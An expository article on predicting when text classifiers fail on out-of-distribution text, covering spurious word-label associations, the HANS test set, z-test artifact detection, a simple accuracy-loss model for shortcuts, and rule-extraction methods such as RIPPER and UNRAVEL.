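# Predicting out-of-distribution failure of text classifiers from learned rules and training-data associations

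## What it means to predict a classifier's failure on new kinds of text

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers usually test it on texts from the same source as its training texts. A classifier can score well on such a test and then do much worse on text from elsewhere, often because it relies on an association (a statistical link in the training data between a text pattern and a label) that does not hold in the new text. Researchers have tried to predict these failures. Some methods write out the associations as readable rules, in the hope that a person can use them to judge where the classifier will go wrong. Whether a person can do this from the rules depends partly on which failure they want to predict.

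### Training and testing a text classifier

Most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text. Developers then fine-tune it on thousands of labelled texts, using a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the correct label a higher probability. They keep some of the labelled texts out of training as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test texts for which the model gives the correct label the highest probability.

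By 2026 developers could also skip task-specific training. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers classification questions without training on the task. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had learned from the paper's own labels. Fine-tuning remains the most accurate option, so what a model learns from its training labels still matters.

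Sentiment analysis, the simplest of the common tasks, is classifying whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates it with three snippets from film reviews. The example model correctly classifies "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a probability of 0.91, and "we never feel anything for these characters" as negative, with a probability of 0.95. It misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving the true label, negative, a probability of only 0.18. The model may have given "handsome" more weight than "unfulfilling", but we can't confirm this from the probabilities alone.

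Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The most common training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 pairs from several genres of English.

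A fact-checking classifier usually receives a claim and a piece of evidence, and labels whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The task closely resembles NLI, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis, and a classifier can likewise guess from the wording of the claim without comparing it with the evidence. Researchers can measure this in NLI by hiding the premise. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on SNLI, an older NLI dataset with three equally common labels. It reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, where no inference is possible. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%.

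### How new text can differ

In-distribution (ID) data are texts from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are texts from a different source, or with a different mix of topics, styles or labels. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, define accuracy on OOD data formally. In slightly simplified notation, let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q a different one. Then

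φ = E[ 1{ f(x) = y } ], where the pairs (x, y) come from Q.

Here x is a text, y its true label and f(x) the model's prediction. The term in braces is 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise, so φ is the expected accuracy on Q. Standard training theory does not guarantee that φ will be close to the accuracy on P. P and Q are joint distributions over texts and labels, so they can differ in more than one way.

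Sometimes only the inputs change. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, call this background shift. In their example of film and book reviews, "best" and "beautifully" signal praise in both, but "movie" is replaced by "book". The effect on accuracy varies. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, on short film-review extracts from SST-2 and tested it on Yelp business reviews, accuracy rose by 0.6 points. When they trained on Yelp and tested on SST-2, it fell by 9.3. A model fine-tuned on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE, a natural language inference set from another domain. The effect also depends on the type of model. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested classifiers on scanned documents from new sources and found that those using the text lost 3 to 4 points, while those using only the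 page image lost 14 to 28.

The link between text and label can also change. "Unpredictable" is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a car's brakes, so a classifier that learned the word from film reviews will misjudge car reviews that contain it. The link can change even when the texts stay the same, because annotators follow different conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan describe a hate-speech dataset whose annotators put posts promoting in-group supremacy under "Incitement to Violence", which is not obvious from the label's name. A model trained on data labeled under a narrower definition would be counted as wrong on those posts.

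Finally, an input may belong to no known class, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Arora and colleagues count unseen classes under semantic shift. Any label the classifier gives such an input is wrong, so it should abstain. Larson and Leach treat this as a separate problem from classifying familiar kinds of document that come from an unfamiliar source. Rules that link patterns to labels are mainly relevant to inputs that have a correct label.

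### Lexical overlap and the HANS test set

An association is a fact about the training data, while a rule says that the model tends to predict a given label when a given pattern is present. The data can contain an association that the model does not follow as a rule. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that having "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten in MNLI. But when they edited this pattern out in tests on the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa, the predicted probability of contradiction did not drop as expected if the models relied on it. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not what the task asks for, so it may fail on other data.

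McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the standard example in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI models follow a lexical overlap rule, predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The rule gives the right answer for the judge and actor example above, but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

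MNLI's training set mostly supports the rule, with 2,158 full-overlap pairs labeled entailment and 261 labeled otherwise. The label rate, the share of texts with the pattern whose true label is the one the rule predicts, is therefore 89%. Coverage, the share of all texts that contain the pattern, is only 0.6%. An ordinary test therefore does not expose the shortcut. If the test data have the same make-up, a model that gets every exception wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions are also weaker evidence against the rule than their number suggests, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

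McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose the rule. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. A third of the pairs test lexical overlap. The rest test two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) or a complete phrase or clause within the premise (constituent). The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs, so random guessing scores 50%.

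BERT, then the state of the art, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. It was right on 95% of the overlap pairs in HANS when entailment was correct, but on only 16% when it was not. On subsequence pairs, it scored 99% and 4%. When a template swapped subject and object, so that "The doctor saw the lawyer" became "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right. People also found the sentences somewhat hard, and crowd workers averaged 76%. But they were about equally accurate when entailment was correct (75%) and when it was not (77%), so they were unlikely to be following the same rule as BERT.

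The training data seem to be the main cause of the failure. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT got almost every HANS pair right. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT improved less consistently. It scored 0% on passive sentences that entail their hypothesis, probably because the added data contained only passives that do not, and BERT had learned a new shortcut from them.

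The models behind these results are now old. Ravuru and Srivastava reran the test and got 52.4% overall for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 on the same kind of question without fine-tuning. On pairs where entailment is false, GPT-4 was right on all of the overlap pairs and 73.5% of the subsequence pairs, while the much smaller LLaMA2-Chat-13B was right on 42.2% and 6.0%. Fine-tuning on narrow data can still produce the old pattern in newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports 39.2% for a LLaMA model and 45.1% for a Qwen model on the non-entailment half of HANS, after ordinary fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI.

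HANS also shows how loosely researchers use terms for distribution shift. Arora and colleagues class it mainly as background shift because its templates produce unusual syntax. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as a shift in the correlation between labels and word overlap. Both descriptions fit, but only the changed correlation explains why errors fall almost entirely on one label.

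### Dataset, group and single input

"The model will fail on this data" can mean that its accuracy on the whole dataset will drop by some amount, that it will make errors on a particular group of inputs, or that it will get one particular input wrong. An experiment in *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers* (Larson, Singh and colleagues, 2021) includes all three kinds of failure. The researchers trained a small relative of BERT on documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, then tested it on recent documents from other fields.

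Average accuracy over the five document categories fell from about 91% to about 61%, but this average describes few of the categories well. Accuracy on forms fell from 93.2% to 89.3% and on letters stayed at 89.5%, while accuracy on résumés fell from 100% to 44.3% and on news articles from 89.5% to 30.0%. Predicting the overall drop exactly would not have revealed that the model was unreliable on résumés. Even predicting the drop on résumés would not have revealed which ones to check by hand, since the model still classified 44% of them correctly.

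A rule identifies a group of texts, but predicting failure at the other levels takes information that the rule does not contain. A counter-example is a text that contains a rule's pattern but whose true label differs from the rule's. The accuracy a model loses to a shortcut on a new dataset is roughly the share of counter-examples in it times the model's error rate on them. Half of HANS consists of counter-examples, and BERT got about 88% of them wrong, so the shortcut lowered its accuracy by about 44 points. In a dataset with 1% counter-examples, the same model would lose less than one point. Finding the texts that contain the pattern doesn't require true labels, but identifying the counter-examples among them does, and those labels are usually missing in a new domain.

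### Measuring how good a prediction is

The usual measure for single inputs is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC, or AUROC). It works with any warning score that is meant to be higher for wrong predictions. At each alarm threshold, the curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half.

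In this example, the warning score is one minus the probability of the predicted label. Among the three film snippets, the two correct predictions score 0.09 and 0.05, and the wrong one scores 0.18. Adding two invented reviews, a correct prediction that scores 0.30 and a wrong one that scores 0.40, gives six pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.18 against 0.30), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUC of 0.83 is possible whether the model is nearly always right or mostly wrong.

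For whole datasets, researchers often ask whether a method puts them in the right order, from the smallest loss of accuracy to the largest. Spearman's rank correlation ρ answers this. One ranks the datasets by the predicted quantity and again by the measured one, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each dataset, and, if there are no ties among n datasets, computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

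A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated. The sentiment results of Arora and colleagues serve as an example and also show why spotting unusual text differs from predicting errors. They tested two detectors meant to distinguish new texts from texts like the training data. One scored how improbable a text was under a language model tuned on the training texts. The other used the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. The AUC values in the table measure how well each detector separated new texts from old ones, not wrong predictions from right ones. Ranks are in brackets.

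| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | AUC, language model | AUC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → SST-2 | 9.3 (1) | 0.989 (1) | 0.859 (1) |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 6.3 (2) | 0.969 (4) | 0.826 (2) |
| Yelp → IMDB | 5.0 (3) | 0.866 (5) | 0.618 (5) |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 1.8 (4) | 0.979 (3) | 0.662 (4) |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.1 (5) | 0.779 (6) | 0.671 (3) |
| SST-2 → Yelp | −0.6 (6) | 0.987 (2) | 0.575 (6) |

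For the language model, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For confidence, they add up to 8, so ρ = 0.77. Six pairs from three datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, unusual text is often easy to classify. In the last row, the language model identified Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution almost perfectly, yet the classifier did slightly better on them than on its own test set.

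### What a validated warning requires

A rule found by looking through a classifier's errors on new data explains those errors but does not predict them. Among thousands of words and phrases, a few will match the mistakes on any dataset by chance. Whoever issues a validated warning must therefore fix the rule and what it implies (a drop in performance, or a group or list of inputs expected to fail) before seeing the true labels of the new texts.

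The predictions are then compared with measured errors, including errors on texts where no failure was predicted. The document experiment by Larson and colleagues includes a small example. They suspected that their classifiers relied on words that name the category, such as "invoice" on invoices, so they deleted those words from the new documents. For the model with the larger training set, accuracy on invoices fell from 69.2% to 46.2%. It fell by about four points on forms and one point on letters, and did not change on résumés or news articles. The results clearly supported the suspicion for invoices but gave it little or no support for the other categories. There were only 26 invoices, so the drop amounts to six predictions.

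Wrong labels also make measured error rates less reliable. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 documents in RVL-CDIP, the source of that larger training set, and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, nearly nine times the error rate of the best models on it. Some apparent failures on new data will also be due to annotators' mistakes or differences in labeling conventions.

The warning must also predict failure better than the classifier's own confidence, which is the obvious baseline because every classifier already outputs it. If a rule flags the same texts that low confidence would have flagged, it may help explain the failures, but it doesn't improve the prediction. One would expect confidence to do badly when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut can make it confident in a wrong answer. In the tests by Arora and colleagues, confidence separated HANS from MNLI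 with an AUC of only 0.55, while the language model reached 0.98. These figures measure how well each method tells the two datasets apart, so they don't show whether a rule would find individual errors any better than confidence does.

HANS meets part of this standard. McCoy and colleagues used the model designs and the make-up of MNLI to predict which pairs models would get wrong, then tested the models and found the errors they expected. But they wrote the test sentences to trigger the rule and did not compare their prediction with a baseline, so the result does not show how often the rule would cause errors in text that people write for their own purposes. To establish how often their rules cause such errors, methods such as DISCO, which mines rules from training data automatically, have to be tested on text that nobody designed around those rules.

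## When an association in the training data causes errors elsewhere

In a large training set, many words are associated with particular labels. To predict errors on new text, we have to identify the associations that the classifier relies on and that no longer hold in that text. Theorists have studied both conditions and have also debated which associations a dataset should contain.

### Competency problems and the z-test

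In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position in that argument. They hold that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task with this property a competency problem. Each label should be correct for an equal share of the texts that contain any given word, which is half if there are two labels and a third if there are three. They reason that a competent speaker does not judge a text by one word. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so the sentiment depends on how it combines with the words around it.

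Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write and select the texts. Gardner and colleagues model the process as rejection sampling. A person draws an example from an unbiased source with two labels, 1 and 0. If the example contains a certain word and has label 0, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Everything else stays in the dataset. In the unbiased source, examples with the word split evenly between the labels. After the rejections, only 1 − r examples with label 0 remain for every one with label 1, so the share with label 1 is

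p(y = 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The value of p is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when the person rejects every such example. This model describes the outcome of many kinds of bias well enough to analyze, although nobody collects data in quite this way. It also implies that collecting more data by the same procedure would not reduce the bias. The observed share varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of examples containing the word, so a larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect.

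The z-test measures how strong the evidence for an association is. If p̂ is the observed label rate of a word and p₀ the rate one would expect without any association, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, so p₀ = 1/3, and 40% of the examples containing some word are labeled "neutral". With 100 occurrences, the standard error is 0.047 and z is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, the standard error is 0.0047 and z is about 14. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 1% divided by the number of words, to correct for multiple tests. At that level, a word counts as an artifact, their term for a statistically detectable association, if its z exceeds about 5. Even a mild bias passes this threshold if the word occurs often enough. In a two-label dataset, r = 0.1 gives a label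 rate of only 52.6%, but z passes 5 after about 9,000 occurrences.

Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information. In a balanced dataset, this measure depends only on the share of a word's examples that have a given label, so it favors words that almost always appear with one label, such as "nobody" with "contradiction" in SNLI. The z-test also picks out very common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. "For" and "to" had the two highest z-values for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment".

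The test needs adjusting when the labels are not equally common. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied it to commonsense statements, only about 22% of which are labeled plausible. They therefore set p₀ to each label's overall share, and they ignored words that occur fewer than 20 times. *Competency Problems* also inspired z-filtering, a data-cleaning method introduced in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022). The algorithm builds a dataset batch by batch and rejects any example with a feature that is already too strongly associated with the example's label.

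To test whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave two fine-tuned models single-word inputs. They entered each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the predicted probabilities. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned here on SNLI, the label's probability was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

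The experiment shows that the words influence the models, but it can't show that they cause errors. A lone word has no correct NLI label, so no prediction for it can be wrong. In a real sentence pair, the other words may outweigh the effect, and a shift of 14.7 points changes the prediction only if two labels were already close. Gardner and colleagues caution that the models may treat the words differently in context.

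Gardner and colleagues also offer indirect evidence that the associations do harm. They found far fewer artifacts in the part of SNLI that an earlier filtering method had marked as "ambiguous" than in a random sample of the same size, and models trained on that part had generalized better than models trained on the full set. But the ambiguous examples may differ from the rest in other ways that affect generalization, such as difficulty.

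### Which associations are harmful

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that associations between words and labels arise in ordinary language without any biased annotators. He used a toy grammar for short reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of the reviews are positive. If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, perhaps 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Suppose also that one in ten positive sentences and one in ten negative sentences contain a negation, as in "the sushi isn't delicious". Positive adjectives then appear in nine in ten positive sentences and one in ten negative sentences, so 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" or a similar word are positive. That rate would fall to 50% only if reviewers negated half of their sentences. In a richer grammar, more such conditions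 would have to hold at once, so almost no real dataset could satisfy the competency assumption.

"Pizza" and "delicious" would both get a high z, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein regards associations like the one with "pizza" as the ones to worry about, because the share of reviewers who like pizza can easily change from one domain to the next, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable. The z-test can't distinguish the two kinds because it uses only counts. It can also miss words that matter. If reviewers negated exactly half of their sentences, "isn't" and "delicious" would both have a z near zero, although changing either would flip the label. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which associations are harmful takes domain knowledge.

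The two sides have partly different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" helps a system classify film reviews accurately, but they want to remove its association with the label to test whether a machine understands language. Someone who wants to predict a drop in accuracy has no reason to object to an association that will hold in the new text, so Eisenstein's view is more useful for that purpose.

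Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe the effects of editing a text. The probability of necessity is how often replacing a word would change the label, among texts that contain the word and have a certain label. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the word would produce that label, among texts that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis is often necessary for contradiction but rarely sufficient, and Joshi and colleagues put word overlap and entailment in the same class. A good classifier should ignore the director's name, but it has to use "not" in combination with the other words. A rule such as "not → contradiction" therefore simplifies a relationship the classifier needs to use, and finding the word influential does not show that anything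 is wrong. Measuring the two probabilities is laborious because a person has to judge the edited texts.

Whether an association is harmful also depends on where one uses the model. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing optimization algorithms automatically, defines a feature as spurious if, during training but not in deployment, it adds information about the target beyond what the core features provide. The same feature in the same model can therefore be spurious for one new dataset and harmless for another. For example, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words in NLI are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

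An association can also carry over to new data and help there. *FinNLI* (2025) describes a set of financial sentence pairs, some with hypotheses written by a Llama language model. In those hypotheses, the word "influenced" went with the neutral label with a z of 60. An NLI model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored lower on the financial pairs, which were out-of-distribution for it, after z-filtering removed those with the strongest associations. According to *FinNLI*, the model had probably classified the removed pairs correctly by using similar biases from its own training data. If so, the shortcuts raised its accuracy on the new domain, and a warning of failure based on them would have been wrong.

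Checking single words for associations with labels is not enough to rule out shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is associated with either label. A classifier can still memorize the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing longer and longer combinations of words would eventually leave the classifier nothing to learn from. It would also remove useful default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

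### When a classifier relies on the association

An association in the training data causes errors only if the classifier uses it. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), whether a model uses a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. In one experiment, image classifiers could identify birds from the bird itself, which predicted the label 99% of the time, or from the background. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy fell on pictures where the background didn't match the bird. It fell much more than it would for an ideal statistical classifier, so the background must also have been easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a similar result for pretrained language models. Lovering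 and colleagues (2021) could predict a feature's influence from how extractable it was after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, express the trade-off as an inequality. Let α be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the shortcut and of the correct feature. In a simplified model of training, the network learns the shortcut first if

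βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ.

Early in training, the network is expected to misclassify examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label if the shortcut is strong enough relative to the correct feature. A shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time only has to be 1.1 times as strong as the correct feature, while one that agrees 60% of the time has to be five times as strong. Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown, so their theorem can't be applied directly to a word from a real dataset. It also doesn't establish what happens later in training.

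*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process further for a small network. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, so neither input is informative alone, as in a competency problem. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If λ is very small (it has to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows), the shortcut then suppresses the correct solution. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions, even after enough training to learn the task had there been no shortcut. When λ stays constant, simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn the correct solution too, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

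Other work also finds that shortcuts persist. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found in experiments that networks retained a spurious feature even after they had fully learned the correct one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, features favored by an imbalance in the data keep a large influence on the output after training, and it reports similar behavior in two nonlinear networks.

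A stronger association in the training data does not always make a model rely on it more, so the risks cannot always be ranked from the data alone. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where a stronger association led to less reliance. They trained very small transformers (the type of network behind BERT and its successors) to say whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to look only at the largest number. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point got all 2,048 counter-examples right.

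| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer models have one attention head and the two-layer models have two. A stronger association made it harder for the one-layer models to stop relying on the shortcut, as one would expect, but easier for the two-layer models. Chou and Hoang's explanation is that a model that has learned the shortcut well makes almost no errors on the examples that fit it, so the exceptions dominate further training. They suggest that a model with enough capacity can then switch to the correct rule. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational so far.

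The training procedure also affects whether a model relies on a shortcut. When Chou and Hoang increased weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, 21 of 30 larger models still succeeded at the 90% level, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly pure shortcut use. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that updating the network on all examples at once favors shortcuts, while updating it on small random batches favors the correct features. In their tests on colored digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on color.

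These studies use small networks, artificial tasks or images, so their numbers do not transfer to a fine-tuned language model. They do show that two models trained on the same data can rely on the same association to very different degrees, so the label rate in the training set is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. In real text, the "always" and "never" pattern in MNLI is a strong association that BERT and RoBERTa did not appear to depend on.

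### How much accuracy a shortcut costs

Some simple arithmetic connects reliance on a rule to lost accuracy. The model below is a simplified illustration and does not come from any of the papers above. It uses five quantities:

- c is the rule's coverage.
- f is the override rate, the share of texts with the pattern on which the pattern alone decides the prediction.
- q is the rule's label rate.
- a is the accuracy on texts with the pattern when the rule does not decide.
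- b is the accuracy on texts without the pattern.

When the pattern decides, the prediction is right with probability q. Accuracy on texts with the pattern is therefore fq + (1 − f)a, and overall

accuracy = c[fq + (1 − f)a] + (1 − c)b.

If only the label rate changes, from q to q′, everything else cancels and the loss is cf(q − q′).

Suppose a pattern occurs in 20% of texts and decides the prediction in half of them, and the classifier is right 90% of the time otherwise (a = b = 0.9). If the rule is right 95% of the time on the original data (q = 0.95), accuracy is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.905, or 90.5%. If q falls to 0.5 in the new domain, accuracy falls to 86%. If q stays at 0.95, accuracy doesn't fall, even though the classifier relies on the shortcut just as heavily. The shortcut slightly raises accuracy on the original data because the rule is right more often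 than the classifier's other reasoning, so choosing the model with the best in-distribution score would favor keeping it.

The formula also limits how much a rule can lower accuracy. The label rate lies between 0 and 1, so with c and f as above, accuracy must be between 81% and 91%. A rule with tiny coverage can't lower accuracy much unless its coverage grows. At the overlap rule's coverage in MNLI, the loss could not exceed 0.6 points, but in HANS every pair contains the pattern.

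When coverage rises, accuracy can rise or fall, depending on q. If the pattern in the example became three times as common and q stayed at 0.95, accuracy would rise to 91.5%. If q instead fell to 0.5, accuracy would drop to 78%. Counting how often the pattern occurs in the new text therefore shows how much it could affect accuracy, but not whether accuracy will go up or down.

The formula assumes that overrides are independent of the true label, which is probably not quite true. A classifier may well follow "delicious" when nothing in the sentence contradicts it and be less likely to do so when there is a negation. Suppose q′ = 0.5 and the pattern determines the prediction in 70% of the texts where the rule is right but only 30% of the counter-examples. The average override rate is still 50%, but accuracy falls to 88% instead of 86%. The formula also handles only one rule at a time. If two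 patterns always occur together, adding their separate losses counts the same errors twice.

A more serious problem is that f and a may change along with q. If the formula's assumptions hold and a is the same for every label, one can estimate f by subtracting the accuracy on counter-examples from the accuracy on texts where the rule is right. Joshi and colleagues report these accuracies for a larger version of RoBERTa, trained on MNLI. On MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise, the model scored 97.1% when the correct label was entailment and 93.6% when it was not, so f would be 0.035. On HANS, it scored 99.9% and 56.2%, so f would be 0.44.

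Knowing the rule and both label rates was not enough to predict the size of the failure on HANS. Someone who had estimated f and a on MNLI and knew that q′ is 0.5 in HANS would have predicted an accuracy of about 95%, but the actual accuracy was 78%. Joshi and colleagues point out that the HANS counter-examples require the model to understand things that are rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences and the adverb "probably". The model may fall back on overlap more often when it can't handle the rest of the sentence, or it may find these sentences harder.

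Developers can learn some of these quantities before they have labels from the new domain. They can calculate the old coverage and label rate from the training data. They can estimate f by testing the model, for example by removing the pattern or comparing accuracy on counter-examples, though the estimate may not hold in the new domain. Unlabeled text from the new domain gives the new coverage, but not the new label rate.

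A small number of labels can be enough to estimate q′ if people label only texts that contain the pattern. With 100 such texts, the margin of error is about 10 points when q′ is near 0.5. In the example, where cf = 0.1, that adds a margin of only 1 point to the estimate of overall accuracy. Labeling 100 random texts and measuring accuracy directly would leave a margin of about 7 points, but that measurement would include errors from all causes, not just one rule.

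Without labels, someone has to estimate q′ from knowledge of the new domain, which is easier for some rules than for others. Someone told that a classifier treats "unpredictable" as praise will expect errors on car reviews, but few people could predict whether "for" will still be associated with the neutral label in a different set of sentence pairs.

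## Mining rules from the training data: the DISCO method and its tests

A developer has to know which shortcuts a classifier has before estimating how much harm they could do. Rule extraction methods search for these shortcuts automatically. They take a trained classifier and a set of texts and produce readable rules such as "if the text contains 'circuit', the model predicts 'electronics'". According to the 2024 paper that introduced DISCO, the method's rules also help people assess the risk on OOD data.

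### Rules that imitate a trained network

One way to extract rules is to fit a simple rule-based classifier to the predictions of a complex one. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, did this for a small neural network that sorted newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. For each post, they calculated how much a tiny change in each word's input value would change the network's output for the topic it had predicted. They multiplied this gradient by the word's value and kept only the sign. Each word became 1 if it raised the probability of the predicted topic, −1 if it lowered it, and 0 if it was absent or had no effect. They kept the 1,000 most informative of the 30,346 words and ran RIPPER, a standard algorithm that adds conditions to a rule until it fits, then removes those that do not help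 on held-back examples.

Such rules are usually scored by fidelity, which is how well they reproduce the model's predictions, correct or not. Here fidelity was 0.80, an F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged over the topics. Precision was 0.95 and recall 0.69, so when a rule applied, it nearly always matched the network's prediction, but the rules missed about three in ten predictions. The simple "circuit" rule matched 32 posts, and the network assigned all of them to electronics. Another electronics rule had nine conditions, eight of which required words such as "key" and "medication" to be absent, so the network apparently assigned posts to electronics partly because they lacked words associated with other topics.

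The rules also depended on RIPPER's settings. Fidelity varied with a standard deviation of 10% to 18%, depending on the topic, and the researchers reported the best run. Rule lists that scored within 1% of the best one shared only 50% to 79% of its rules on average, but classified 94% to 97% of the posts the same way. If several words usually occur together, the algorithm may list only one of them, so an unlisted word may still influence the network. A developer who checks new text only for the listed words could therefore overlook a risk.

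The 2018 algorithm learned its rules from the same posts that the rules described. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020), the same researchers learned rules from the training texts and measured fidelity on separate test texts. Their new method, UNRAVEL, explains LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Its rules use skipgrams, sequences of one to four words that may skip up to two words in between, so they can distinguish "no infection" from "infection".

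On sentences from the film-review dataset SST-2, UNRAVEL reached a fidelity of 80.2% with 87 rules, against 70.3% with 10 rules for Anchors, an earlier method. On hospital discharge notes, 16 rules reproduced the predictions of a sepsis classifier with a fidelity of 97.9%, while a baseline that ignored the network's gradients reached 61.7% with 825 rules. Part of this advantage may come from what UNRAVEL's rules test, which is how important a phrase was to the network's prediction. Calculating that importance requires running the network first.

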